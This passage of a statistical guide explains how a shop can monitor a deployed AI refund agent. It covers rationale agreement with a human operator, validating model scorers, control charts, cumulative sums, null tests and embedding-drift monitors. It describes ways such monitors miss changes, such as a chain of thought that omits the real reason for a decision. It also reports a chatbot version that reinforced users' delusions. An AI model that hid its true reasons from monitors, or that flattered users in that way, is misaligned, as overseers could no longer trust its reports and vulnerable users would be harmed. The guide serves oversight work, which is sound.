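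These are the two extremes, so the best possible score lies between 85% and 92% (the square root of 0.85), as long as the operator's second answer doesn't depend on the first. The refund agent is therefore 5 points below the operator's repeat rate and 5 to 12 points below the best score any agent could reach. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a related bound for groups. If annotators tend to be right about the same items, their average accuracy against an ideal answer can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, where the average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves.

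A repeat rate also has to come from enough cases. If the operator repeated 34 of 40 reasons, the true rate could plausibly be from 71% to 93%. Estimating it to within 5 points takes about 200 repeats, as much work as a month's sample, so the shop will probably have to collect them over several months. The gap between the two judgements should be long enough for the operator to forget the first, since remembering it would make the repeat rate too high.

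### Disagreement between operators

Medical researchers often measure a person's agreement with themselves separately from agreement between people. In *Clinical scale of artificial intelligence-based nerve segmentation on ultrasound*, for example, seven experts rated the same material twice, which allowed both comparisons. The distinction matters because a model can learn one person's habits. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found that models could beat the usual agreement between experts on brain recordings labelled by a single team, because they had learned that team's judgement. A refund agent with one operator should likewise be compared with how often that operator makes the same judgement twice, rather than with the agreement rate among everyone in the shop.

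If two people share the operator's job, the shop can use their repeat rates to find out whether they see requests differently. Suppose each repeats their own main reason 85% of the time. If both had the same chance of giving any particular reason on each request, they would also match each other about 85% of the time. If they match only 70% of the time, inconsistency can't explain the gap, and the two have stable differences of view.

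Some of those differences will be mistakes that checking the file resolves. For example, one person may have misread the date or overlooked the courier's report. Others come from a vague clause in the policy. The rest are legitimate, because both people have the facts right, the policy allows both reasons, and each would give the same reason again after hearing the other's. Menzner and Leidner recommend preserving such disagreement for later analysis instead of hiding it behind a threshold.

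The agent's figures should then appear separately for each operator. A pooled figure would count the operators' disagreement with each other against the agent. It would also hide cases where the agent follows one operator closely and largely ignores the other. If the agent needs a single standard, the shop has to decide whose judgement counts on which requests, because statistics can't determine that.

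### Validating a model as scorer

A shop that handles 200 requests a month may want a model to decide whether two reasons match. To validate the model, people mark a sample of the same pairs without seeing its marks, and the shop compares the two sets of marks. Overall agreement is a poor test because most pairs match, so a model that marked every pair as a match would do well.

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built a system that turns the log of an agent's actions into a structured report and then into a short narrative. A model and a human annotator rated the narratives on several criteria. The researchers reduced each rating to good or bad to calculate raw agreement, and used the full scale to calculate a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. They also counted how many narratives with a bad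 rating from the human also got one from the model.

| Criterion (narratives rated) | Raw agreement | Weighted kappa | Failures the model caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the structured report (63) | 94% | −0.09 | 0 of 3 |
| Well written (86) | 84% | 0.52 | 7 of 16 |
| Complete (86) | 79% | 0.28 | 9 of 25 |
| Faithful to what the agent did (86) | 74% | 0.63 | 14 of 16 |
| Good overall (86) | 67% | 0.41 | 11 of 33 |

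The criterion with the highest raw agreement is the one on which the model caught no failures. The human objected to three narratives and the model to one other, and they agreed on the remaining 59 because nearly everything was good. With only three failures, this isn't strong evidence that the model is bad at the task, but the 94% is no evidence that it is good. The model did much better at spotting narratives that misdescribed what the agent had done, although the percentages imply that it flagged about 34 narratives to find those 14. (For that criterion, the model worked from the structured report and the human from the original log.)

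A scorer that misses mismatches also understates changes in the match rate. Suppose the shop's scorer passes every true match but catches only 36% of mismatches, the rate at which this model caught incomplete narratives. If the true match rate fell 15 points, from 80% to 65%, the measured rate would fall only about 5 points, from 92.8% to 87.4%.

If the shop knows its scorer's error rates, it can correct for them:

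True rate = (scored rate − share of mismatches passed) / (share of matches passed − share of mismatches passed)

For example, if a scorer passes 95% of matches, 10% of mismatches and 80% of all cases, the implied true agreement rate is (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 82%.

The direction of a model's errors matters as much as their number. In *CheckerBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and the majority of three people agreed on 556 of 600 judgements about programs that search code for faults. In the 44 disagreements, the model's judgement was positive 23 times and the people's 21 times, so the model's total of positive judgements nearly matched theirs (334 against 332). The model grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) agreed with people on 88.3% of legal answers but was far too strict. Of all answers, it failed 10.8% that people had passed and passed 0.9% that people had failed, which would put the overall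 pass rate at 62% instead of 72%. Some of the answers it wrongly failed were consistent with the facts but lacked detail, much like "wrote promptly".

The correction also assumes that the scorer's error rates stay the same, but they may change if the kinds of reasons do. Li and colleagues measured judges' accuracy separately for different types of flaw. In 139 hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the better answer 80.8% of the time when the worse one contained an invented fact, but only 36.7% when it left out an important condition. Guessing would get 50%, and the result was probably lower because the researchers had also had a model add correct statements to the worse answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the most accurate judge overall, and Llama-3.3-70B, the best on omissions, was third from the bottom. The set had only 30 omission pairs, the models are no longer current, and most of the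 judges scored above 90% on most conditions in the full, easier benchmark. Still, a scorer with this weakness would give "wrote promptly" full marks, and its error rate would rise in any month with more late returns.

Li and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score the judges' explanations, and checked its scores against a person's on 120 of them. The two agreed on 110, with a kappa of 0.826. In the other ten, the model rejected an explanation that the person accepted, six times over omitted conditions. The paper reports a false-negative rate of 12.8%, which is these ten as a share of the 78 explanations the model rejected. As a share of the 52 the person accepted, the rate is 19%. The researchers deliberately included every rejected explanation they had, so neither figure describes ordinary use. With the usual mix, the model would wrongly reject fewer than 2% of good explanations.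 The person could see the model's verdicts while marking, so the agreement is probably too high, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

A scorer's agreement with people should also be judged against how often people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa of 0.71), and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (0.76). But a scorer can come close to human agreement overall and still fail on cases that people find clear. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a model to sort chatbot responses into four categories, based on what the chatbot did with a claim after a user disputed it. The model's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between two people. Yet when both people chose the same category, the model chose it only 44.9% of the time. The shop should therefore check its scorer separately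 on pairs where two people agree.

One human annotator isn't enough, because people differ in how strict they are. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with another on 94.1%, though the two annotators labelled different samples. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators gave the same label to an image only 57.6% of the time on average. The model judge had a kappa of 0.729 with their majority view, higher than the kappa between any two annotators. Part of that advantage arises because a majority view is steadier than any one annotator's. The model's kappa with individual annotators was between 0.53 and 0.58, about the same as another person's would be.

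### The confidence interval

Even with a perfect scorer, 180 requests are only a sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n independent cases is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 144 matches out of 180, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 180) = 0.058, so the interval runs from 74% to 86%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, gives 73.6% to 85.2%. It is the better choice for the 20 requests with different decisions, where 5 matches give an interval of 11% to 47%. For the sample of 100 risky and 100 ordinary requests, the weighting widens the margin on the 80% to about 7 percentage points.

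Kappa also needs a confidence interval. If chance agreement is fixed at 0.46, dividing the margin of 0.058 by 0.54 (1 − 0.46) gives a rough interval of 0.52 to 0.74. With more than two raters, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa and the standard error that common software prints beside it. Gwet shows in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the usual formula for this standard error is invalid for confidence intervals.

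These calculations assume that requests are independent, but at a shop many aren't. One customer may send six requests about the same order, or dozens of customers may fill in the same complaint template. The agent is likely to give the same reason for every request in such a group, and so is the operator. If the agent's reason matches the operator's on one request, it will probably match on the rest, so the sixth request adds much less information than the first.

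For groups of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between matches within a group. If the 180 requests came from 30 templates, with six requests each and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3. The 180 requests then give as much information as 60 independent ones, and the interval widens from 74–86% to 70–90%.

The shop doesn't need to know the correlation to allow for it. Software can draw 30 templates at random from the 30, with repeats allowed, take all the requests from each, and recalculate the match rate. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Vineis and colleagues resampled whole questions in this way for their human ratings, which covered 32 logs but only 12 different questions. They warn that with about 12 groups even this interval is too narrow. A shop whose sample comes from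 a handful of templates or customers would do better to include more templates or customers and judge fewer requests from each.

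## Detecting a change in agreement over time

In the refund example, rationale match fell from 144 of 180 cases (80%) in the first month to 117 of 180 (65%) in the sixth. As before, all the shop's figures are illustrative. The 95% margin for the difference between two rates, each from n independent cases, is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.16/180 + 0.2275/180) = 0.091

The 15-point fall has an interval of about 6 to 24 points. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but it leaves the size quite uncertain. Outcome agreement was 180 of 200 in both months, so the estimated change is zero, with a margin of about 6 points either way.

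This comparison may come very late. If the agent's reasons changed in month two, the shop has approved and refused refunds for four months without knowing about the change. The operator could compare every new month with the first one, but each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. The shop needs a rule that it can apply every week and whose false alarm rate it can predict.

### The baseline

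The baseline is the period against which the operator compares later agreement. The agent's model, its instructions and the returns policy should all stay the same during that period. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, a guide to charting proportions, describes setting limits either from the data of an initial period or from a fixed standard. The shop's 80% comes from an initial period. A rule such as "the agent must match at least 75% of the time" would be a fixed standard, and it would still work if the first month happened to be unusual.

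A steady baseline can also be a bad one. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for monitoring AI agents at financial institutions, sets four conditions for a valid baseline. The test cases must cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases and hostile inputs. The agent's reasoning must not vary too much from case to case. There must be enough cases (500 for the riskiest agents), and people must have read at least 10% of the reasoning and found it acceptable. These conditions also suit the shop, except that the 10% minimum is unnecessary because its operator reads every case in the sample.

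The baseline is also an estimate, with an interval of 74% to 86%, and this uncertainty greatly affects false alarms. Three months of judging would reduce the margin of error from about 6 points to about 3.

After a model update, Narayanan and Nagaraj would discard the baseline and build a new one, because they compare texts with earlier texts and a new model may write differently while reasoning just as well. Rationale match doesn't have this problem, since 80% means the same thing for any model. The shop should therefore mark the update on its chart and keep the old baseline. If it started afresh after every update, five updates that each lowered rationale match by 3 points would lower it by 15 points in total without any one of them looking serious.

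No official standard specifies what a baseline should contain or how far agreement may fall before someone acts. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They list baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice, drift detection as a barrier, and the lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring methods as a gap affecting every kind of monitoring. One participant said it is often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how."

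Rao and colleagues record what practitioners find difficult but don't recommend a threshold. A shop has to choose its own and write it down before the results come in, because an operator who sees a bad week first will be tempted to set the threshold just below that week's result.

### Live cases, anchor cases and how often to judge them

The operator should follow two sets of cases, live and anchor. Live cases are a random sample of the requests customers send. They show how the agent is doing on current work, including kinds of request that nobody foresaw, but the mix changes from week to week. Anchor cases stay the same, so a change in the mix can't affect them. However, they won't reveal a change in how the agent treats requests unlike any in the set. For example, if the shop chose its anchors before it had a promotion for new customers, they may include very few on-time returns from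 new accounts.

The agent should receive the anchor cases in the same form as live ones, with the payment step disconnected and no memory of earlier runs. Its answers can vary between runs, so it helps to run each case several times. The operator's memory can't be reset, so they should judge the anchors less often, perhaps every few months, and without their earlier notes.

Anchor cases also allow a more sensitive comparison, because each case can be compared with itself across rounds. Only cases that switch between match and mismatch show the direction of change. Suppose 12 anchor cases change from match to mismatch between two rounds and 2 change from mismatch to match. If agreement had not changed overall, each of these 14 cases would be equally likely to switch in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The same net loss of 10 matches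 would be weaker evidence if 40 cases had become mismatches and 30 had become matches.

There is no agreed answer on how often to judge live cases either. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the workshop findings in March 2026, lists the right frequency among its open questions, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The shop can judge only as many cases as the operator has time for. It gets 200 requests a month, or about 46 a week, and the operator and the agent decide about 41 of those the same way. The calculations below use 40. Events such as a new model version, a change to the agent's instructions or a new returns policy justify an immediate extra round of anchor cases.

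### A weekly control chart

A control chart plots the match rate for each week and raises an alarm when a week falls outside fixed limits. The usual limits are three standard errors from the baseline:

Lower limit = p − 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.80 − 3 × √(0.80 × 0.20/40) = 0.61

In a week of 40 cases, 25 matches (62.5%) are just enough to avoid an alarm, and 24 (60%) cause one. If the true match rate is still 80%, a week with 24 or fewer matches occurs about once in 340 weeks, or six and a half years.

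With limits that give so few false alarms, the chart often misses a real change. If the true rate falls to 65%, the average week has 26 matches, which is inside the limits. Only about three weeks in ten have 24 or fewer matches, which triggers the alarm. The alarm therefore comes after 3.3 weeks on average, but the shop has about a one in six chance of waiting more than five weeks (0.695⁵ = 0.16).

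Larger groups would make each point on the chart more reliable. With 180 cases a month, the lower limit would be 71%, and if the true agreement rate were 65%, the monthly figure would fall below that limit about 95% of the time. But the operator would have to wait until the end of the month to see this, even if the agent's reasons changed in the first week.

Reading a weekly chart one week at a time also discards information. A single week at 65% is unremarkable, but four such weeks make 104 matches out of 160, which would be very unusual for an agent whose true rate is 80%. Some teams add rules to catch several low weeks in a row. A cumulative sum combines results across weeks more systematically.

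### A cumulative sum

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart in 1954. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* notes that it was first used in industrial production, and hospitals now use it to monitor surgeons. Lecture slides from the University of the Aegean explain that a chart based only on the latest observation works for large, abrupt shifts, but accumulating evidence over time can detect a small, lasting shift much faster.

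The operator has to choose two rates in advance: the normal one, and one bad enough to be worth catching. Here the normal mismatch rate is 20% and the bad one is 35%. Each case then adds a score to the total, using the formula that *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives for any yes-or-no outcome:

Score for a mismatch = ln(0.35/0.20) = +0.56

Score for a match = ln(0.65/0.80) = −0.21

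A mismatch is 1.75 times as likely at the bad rate as at the normal one, so it is evidence for the bad rate. A match is slightly less likely at the bad rate, so it is weaker evidence the other way. The total starts at zero, rises or falls with each case, and goes back to zero whenever it would become negative:

New total = max(0, old total + score)

Suppose the first five cases are a match, a mismatch, a match and two mismatches. The total goes 0, 0.56, 0.35, 0.91, 1.47. With the alarm set at 5, it would take at least nine mismatches in a row to trigger it from a total of zero. In practice, the total usually rises over a mixture of matches and mismatches.

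*Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgery, explains that the floor at zero lets the chart detect a deterioration quickly even after a run of good results. Without the floor, 1,000 ordinary cases at 80% match would lower the total to about −55. If match then fell to 65%, the total would take roughly another 1,000 cases, or half a year of judging, to rise to 5.

At a match rate of 65%, 100 cases contain about 35 mismatches and 65 matches, which raise the total by about 6. At that pace, the total would reach 5 after a little over 80 cases. The average is shorter, at about 70 cases or less than two weeks, because the floor stops matches from lowering the total below zero. At a match rate of 80%, 100 cases would lower the total by about 5.6, so it keeps returning to zero. It still reaches 5 by chance about once in 3,700 cases, or every 93 weeks.

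The table gives the average time until an alarm if the rate changes and then stays at the new level.

| True rationale match | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 340 weeks | 93 weeks |
| 72% | 15 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 65% | 3.3 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 50% | 1.1 weeks | 0.7 weeks |

The two detectors differ most when agreement falls moderately. When agreement drops to 50%, the chart is almost as fast as the other detector, and it is easier to explain to a colleague.

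An alarm means only that the recent cases fit the bad rate better than the normal one. The cause could be the agent, the operator, the cases or the scorer. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* notes that after a signal, monitoring often restarts with a new baseline. The shop should adopt a new baseline only if the operator has looked into the change and accepted it. Otherwise it should reset the total to zero and keep 80% as the normal rate.

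A second total, with the scores reversed, can detect a rise in agreement. Agreement could rise because the agent's stated reasons have improved, but also because a busy operator has started opening the agent's file before making their own judgement.

### False alarms against delay

The comparison in the table is a little unfair to the control chart, because the cumulative sum raises more false alarms. The operator can change this by moving the alarm level. These figures are approximate:

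| Alarm level | Average cases to detect a fall to 65% | Average cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 450 (11 weeks) |
| 5 | 70 | 3,700 (93 weeks) |
| 6.3 | 90 | 13,600 (340 weeks) |

With an alarm level of 6.3, the cumulative sum has as few false alarms as the control chart and still detects the fall about a week earlier. Each step up in the alarm level adds a roughly constant number of cases to the delay but multiplies the time between false alarms, so a slightly higher level is usually worth the extra delay. An operator for whom a few weeks of bad reasons would do great damage may prefer a lower level and accept four or five false alarms a year, each taking perhaps an afternoon of rereading files.

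False alarms come at irregular times, so even with an average of 93 weeks before a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the first year is about 43%. For the control chart it is about 14%. An operator who doesn't expect this may wrongly conclude from an early false alarm that the agent has changed, or that the detector is useless.

The calculations assume that the shop knows its normal rate, but it rarely does. If the first month was lucky and the agent's true rate has always been 76%, the cumulative sum with an alarm at 5 will raise a false alarm about every 600 cases (15 weeks) instead of every 3,700. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) is about this problem, and it also explains how to set the alarm level in the standard case. The shop chooses an acceptable interval between false alarms, then finds the level that produces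 it by an approximation or by simulation. Because the total moves in fixed steps, usually no level gives exactly the chosen interval.

Both detectors also assume that cases are independent. If six requests come from one complaint template and the agent gives the same odd reason for all of them, they add 3.36 to the total. In the earlier example of 30 templates, 180 requests carried only as much information as 60 independent ones. A week of 40 such requests would count as about 13, and the control chart's lower limit would drop from 61% to about 47%. The chart would then miss most falls to 65%. The simplest remedy is to sample only one request per customer or template each week.

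### The null test and the changes it could miss

Before trusting a detector, the shop can run a null test, which means trying the detector on a case where it knows that nothing has changed. For example, the shop can run the same agent twice in one afternoon on the same stored requests and score both sets of reasons against the same notes from the operator. If agreement appears to fall by 15 points between the two runs, something is wrong with the measurement.

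Another version needs no new runs. Software draws 180 cases at random from the baseline, with repeats allowed, to make a simulated baseline, then draws another 40 the same way to make a simulated week. It calculates how far agreement in the simulated week falls below agreement in the simulated baseline, and repeats this 1,000 times. Since all the cases come from the same month, every difference is due to chance. For the shop, about one simulated week in twenty would fall more than 11 or 12 points below the simulated baseline, so a weekly alarm set at that level would give a false alarm about once every 20 weeks.

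The two samples must be the same sizes as in real use. Splitting the baseline into two halves of 90 and comparing those would put the limit at about 10 points. About 8% of ordinary weeks would then cross it instead of 5%, because a week of 40 varies more than a half of 90. That error is small, but the same mistake can be very serious when the monitor compares embeddings.

A few null tests without an alarm are weak evidence that false alarms are rare. If n separate runs produce no alarm, the true share of runs with a false alarm could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence (Şenol, 2026, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*). This upper limit is 78% after two runs and 22% after twelve, and it takes 59 runs without an alarm to bring it below 5%.

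A detector that stays silent may also have been too weak to notice anything. Şenol derives the smallest fall that a simple threshold can reliably detect:

Smallest detectable fall = (1.645 × σ₀ + 0.84 × σ₁) / √n

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are √(p(1 − p)) before and after the fall. The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With a baseline of 80%, a week of 40 cases is enough to reliably detect a fall of about 17 percentage points, and a month of 180 cases is enough for a fall of about 8. If the baseline is estimated from a sample of 180 cases, the monthly figure rises to about 11 points.

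The shop should report this along with any result of "no change". Suppose the second month's match rate had been 141 of 180, or 78%. That would be a fall of less than 2 points from the first month, with a 95% interval from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 7. "No significant change" would be true but rather misleading. "We can rule out a fall of more than about 10 points" shows the owner how large a fall is still possible.

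### Comparing the agent's text with a validated baseline

All of this takes several hours of the operator's time every week, so an organization might prefer to monitor the agent's text automatically. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose this for cases where the agent's decisions look stable but its reasons seem to shift. They imagine an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts approving them for different reasons, which someone could exploit.

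Their monitor works on the chain of thought. The average embedding over the validated runs is the baseline, g, which they call the "Golden Path". The average over the 100 most recent chains of thought is p. The drift is:

D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ × ‖p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. D is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

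Even an agent that hasn't changed will have a D above zero, because two samples never have exactly the same average. To find out how large D gets by chance, software draws 500 chains of thought from the validated set, allowing repeats, and then another 100, and calculates D between the two samples' averages. It does this 1,000 times. For the riskiest group of agents, the limit is the value that only 5% of these results exceed. A D above the limit puts the agent under review, and a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning. If D is more than one and a half times the limit, or if the review takes more than two days, the agent is taken out of service.

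The two-stage response is sensible because a 5% limit will produce false alarms by design. A review causes little disruption, whereas shutting down an agent also blocks every other agent that depends on it.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also tried the half-split calibration, with 250 chains of thought in each sample. It flagged an unchanged agent in the riskiest group about 90% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The error is much larger than in the refund example because D can't go below zero, so extra noise raises it almost every time, whereas noise raises a match rate in some weeks and lowers it in others. The average D between two samples grows with 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, which is 0.008 for two halves of 250 and 0.012, or 50% more, for the 500 and 100 in real use. D also stays within about an eighth of its average in most samples, because the simulation's embeddings had 128 dimensions and random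 differences largely even out over that many. A limit from the half-split is therefore well below nearly every result from an unchanged agent.

With the matched calibration, the monitor separated changed and unchanged agents perfectly. D was 0.6 to 0.9 times the agent's limit for the ten unchanged agents, and 3.3 to 8.3 times the limit for the seven that had drifted. But the test was easy, because the "embeddings" were random vectors, not produced by a language model, and the simulated drift was large, as the paper acknowledges. The results come from a single run with 17 agents. The calibration also assumes that real requests vary in the same way as the validated ones, and Narayanan and Nagaraj list slow changes in the requests among the problems they haven't solved.

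The monitor detects changes in the agent's text but doesn't use the operator's judgement of whether they are good. D would rise if the refund agent improved by starting to read the courier's damage reports, which it used to ignore. If the agent had refused new customers for a bad reason since before the baseline, D could stay near zero for years, unless one of the people who read a tenth of the validated reasoning had objected. Rationale match could detect the bad reason in the first month.

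Embeddings may also change little when a text's meaning is reversed, as Cao and Frias found, so D might hardly move if the agent began to count frequent returns in a customer's favour. An average over 100 texts also dilutes a change that affects only some of them. In the refund example, the share of matching reasons fell by 15 points, so most of the agent's explanations may read as they did before.

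A steady D also doesn't establish that the agent's actual reasons are unchanged, since a chain of thought may leave out what drove the decision. Narayanan and Nagaraj say so and treat D as a signal for review. The shop could run it on every request and judge an extra batch of live cases whenever D crosses its limit.

### When quality measures stay steady and accuracy falls

Other automatic measures assess whether an agent's reasoning looks sound, rather than whether it has changed. Şenol tested whether such measures give early warning of failure in long conversations. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 conversations, tracking something like a budget or the stock in several warehouses over 100 turns. Each turn reported new events and asked a question with one exact answer, so accuracy was known throughout.

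The models answered about 60% of questions correctly over the first five turns but only about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions never became harder. Their average accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher when they received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation so far.

Three of the quality measures needed no answer key. Consistency is how often repeated attempts at the same question give the same answer, coherence is the absence of contradictions between consecutive steps, and stability is how similarly repeated attempts are worded. GPT-4o-mini was the only model with all three measured throughout, and its scores changed as follows.

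| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency fell slowly, and mostly after accuracy had already dropped. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. Şenol's explanation is that a model with the wrong stock figure can reason from it coherently and give the same wrong answer every time. A refund agent that has misread the purchase date could do the same for the rest of a long exchange with a customer.

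He then tested the measures and several detectors, including the cumulative sum, in three ways, and no detector passed any of the tests. In the first test, none detected the early collapse, because it began before any detector had a baseline. The second test was to detect a planned increase in difficulty when the models had the correct summary, without raising alarms in conversations where the difficulty stayed the same. A cumulative sum on accuracy found 6 of 18 increases for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A simple limit on coherence found 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 unchanged conversations. The third test required a quality measure to raise the alarm before accuracy did, for more than one model, and none did.

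The design caused part of this failure. The planned detector averaged 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first planned change came at turn 34. When Şenol removed this restriction afterwards, a cumulative sum on accuracy found 13 to 15 of the 18 changes for each model. But he had set its alarm level using GPT-4o-mini. That level produced no false alarms in 12 unchanged conversations with GPT-4o-mini, but three with Llama-3 70B. A shop that copies another shop's alarm level could also get false alarms.

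A single conversation also contains too little information. In simulations with a starting accuracy of 80%, the detectors had an 80% chance of detecting a drop within 33 turns only if the drop was about 50 points. Combining six conversations reduced the required drop to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10. The shop already has this advantage because its 40 weekly cases come from many customers. To find out whether the agent gets worse during long exchanges, an operator should group cases from many customers by how far the conversation had gone when the agent decided, and compare the groups.

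These were fairly weak models, partly because the test needed models that made some mistakes from the start, and the tasks were all a kind of bookkeeping. The study also didn't measure agreement with an operator. Rationale match, like accuracy, is measured against an outside standard, while consistency, coherence and stability are not. If the agent misreads a date and then reasons correctly from it, those three measures may not change, but its main reason will differ from that of an operator who read the date correctly.

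## Finding out whether the agent, the operator, the cases or the scorer changed

An alarm from the weekly monitoring doesn't show whether the agent, the operator, the cases or the scorer changed. To find out, the shop varies one of the four at a time and keeps the others fixed. It can do this only if it has stored the first month's requests, notes, rationales and scoring instructions.

### One test for each source

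The shop uses 120 requests from the first month as anchor cases. The operator and the agent made the same decision on all of them and gave the same main reason for 96 (80%). For simplicity, suppose neither changes a decision when judging these requests again. As before, the shop's figures are illustrative.

| Possible source | Test | Match if this source hasn't changed | Match found |
|---|---|---|---|
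| Scorer | The first-month scorer marks the stored reasons from month six. | 65% | 118 of 180 (66%) |
| Cases | The shop reweights month six to the first month's mix of requests. | 65% | 70% |
| Agent | The current agent decides the anchor cases, and the scorer compares its reasons with the operator's first-month notes. | 80% | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| Operator | The operator judges the anchor cases again without seeing any earlier answers, and the scorer compares the new reasons with the agent's first-month rationales. | 80% | 95 of 120 (79%) |

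Testing the scorer first makes sense because the test takes almost no time and a changed scorer would distort the other results. The operator's test comes last because judging 120 requests again takes six hours. In this example, the agent and the mix of requests both changed, while the scorer and the operator barely changed.

The reweighting uses the match rate for each type of account. A promotion had doubled requests from new customers, whose requests had always had a lower match rate.

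| Account | Month one | Month six |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 126 of 150 (84%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| New | 18 of 30 (60%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| All | 144 of 180 (80%) | 117 of 180 (65%) |

With month six's match rates and the first month's mix, match would be (150 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.45) / 180 = 70%.

On the anchor cases, 18 requests went from match to mismatch when the current agent decided them, and 6 went the other way. If the agent hadn't changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The operator gave the same main reason as in the first month on 102 of the 120 requests (85%), which is the usual repeat rate. The shop should check that figure as well as the 79%, because the operator's reasons could change on many requests while the total number of matches stayed the same.

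Reweighting corrects only for types of request that the shop records. If all four tests find nothing and the match rate on live cases is still low, the operator should read the recent mismatches to look for a kind of request that isn't in the old files, such as requests about a new product that breaks in a new way.

### When two sources move at once

How much of the 15-point fall is due to the agent and how much to the cases depends on which change the shop counts first. The table's figures, 10 points for the agent and 5 for the cases, come from counting the agent's change first. If the shop counts the cases first, the new mix at the first month's match rates lowers match to 76%, a fall of 4 points, which leaves 11 for the agent. The two answers differ because the agent's match rate fell further on new accounts (15 points) than on established ones (9 points), and new accounts are now more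 common. One point of the fall happened only because both changes occurred, so the shop should report 10 to 11 points for the agent and 4 to 5 for the cases.

Two changes can also cancel each other out. If the agent starts to cite customer history and the operator gradually does the same, the match rate on live cases may stay at 80% and trigger no alarm. The shop should therefore run the agent's and operator's tests every few months, even when the chart looks normal.

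### What can change in the agent

The company that supplies the model may change it without telling the shop. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour. A new safety filter, or a new rule for which model handles a request, can have this effect even if the model's weights stay the same.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the versions. Rerunning the March version changed 2.8% of its answers, and rerunning the June version changed 7.0%, so randomness explains only a small part of the 27%. These models are long out of date, but the method is still useful. In the first month, the shop can run a null test on the anchor cases to measure how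 much its agent's answers vary by chance.

An overall score can hide much of a change. GPT-4's accuracy on medical exam questions fell only from 86.6% in March to 82.4% in June, but 12.2% of its answers were different, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Chen and colleagues also found a case where GPT-4 took the same action but stopped giving reasons. It refused to answer an inappropriate question in both months, but it explained the refusal in a paragraph in March and only apologised in June.

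Those versions carried dates, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a large change under one unchanged name. In its 20-turn conversations, one model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and a chatbot replied. In mid-August 2025, the model that OpenAI offered as gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By early October the ratio had reversed. The comparison covers only 14 scenarios, another model graded the conversations, and the August ones came from an earlier project. But an older model, chatgpt-4o-latest, behaved about the same in both sets, so differences in method probably don't explain the reversal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that neither study states how small a change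 it could have detected.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as on the ChatGPT website. The shop should therefore send the anchor cases to the refund agent through the same software that handles customers' requests. Otherwise, it may be testing a different system from the one its customers use.

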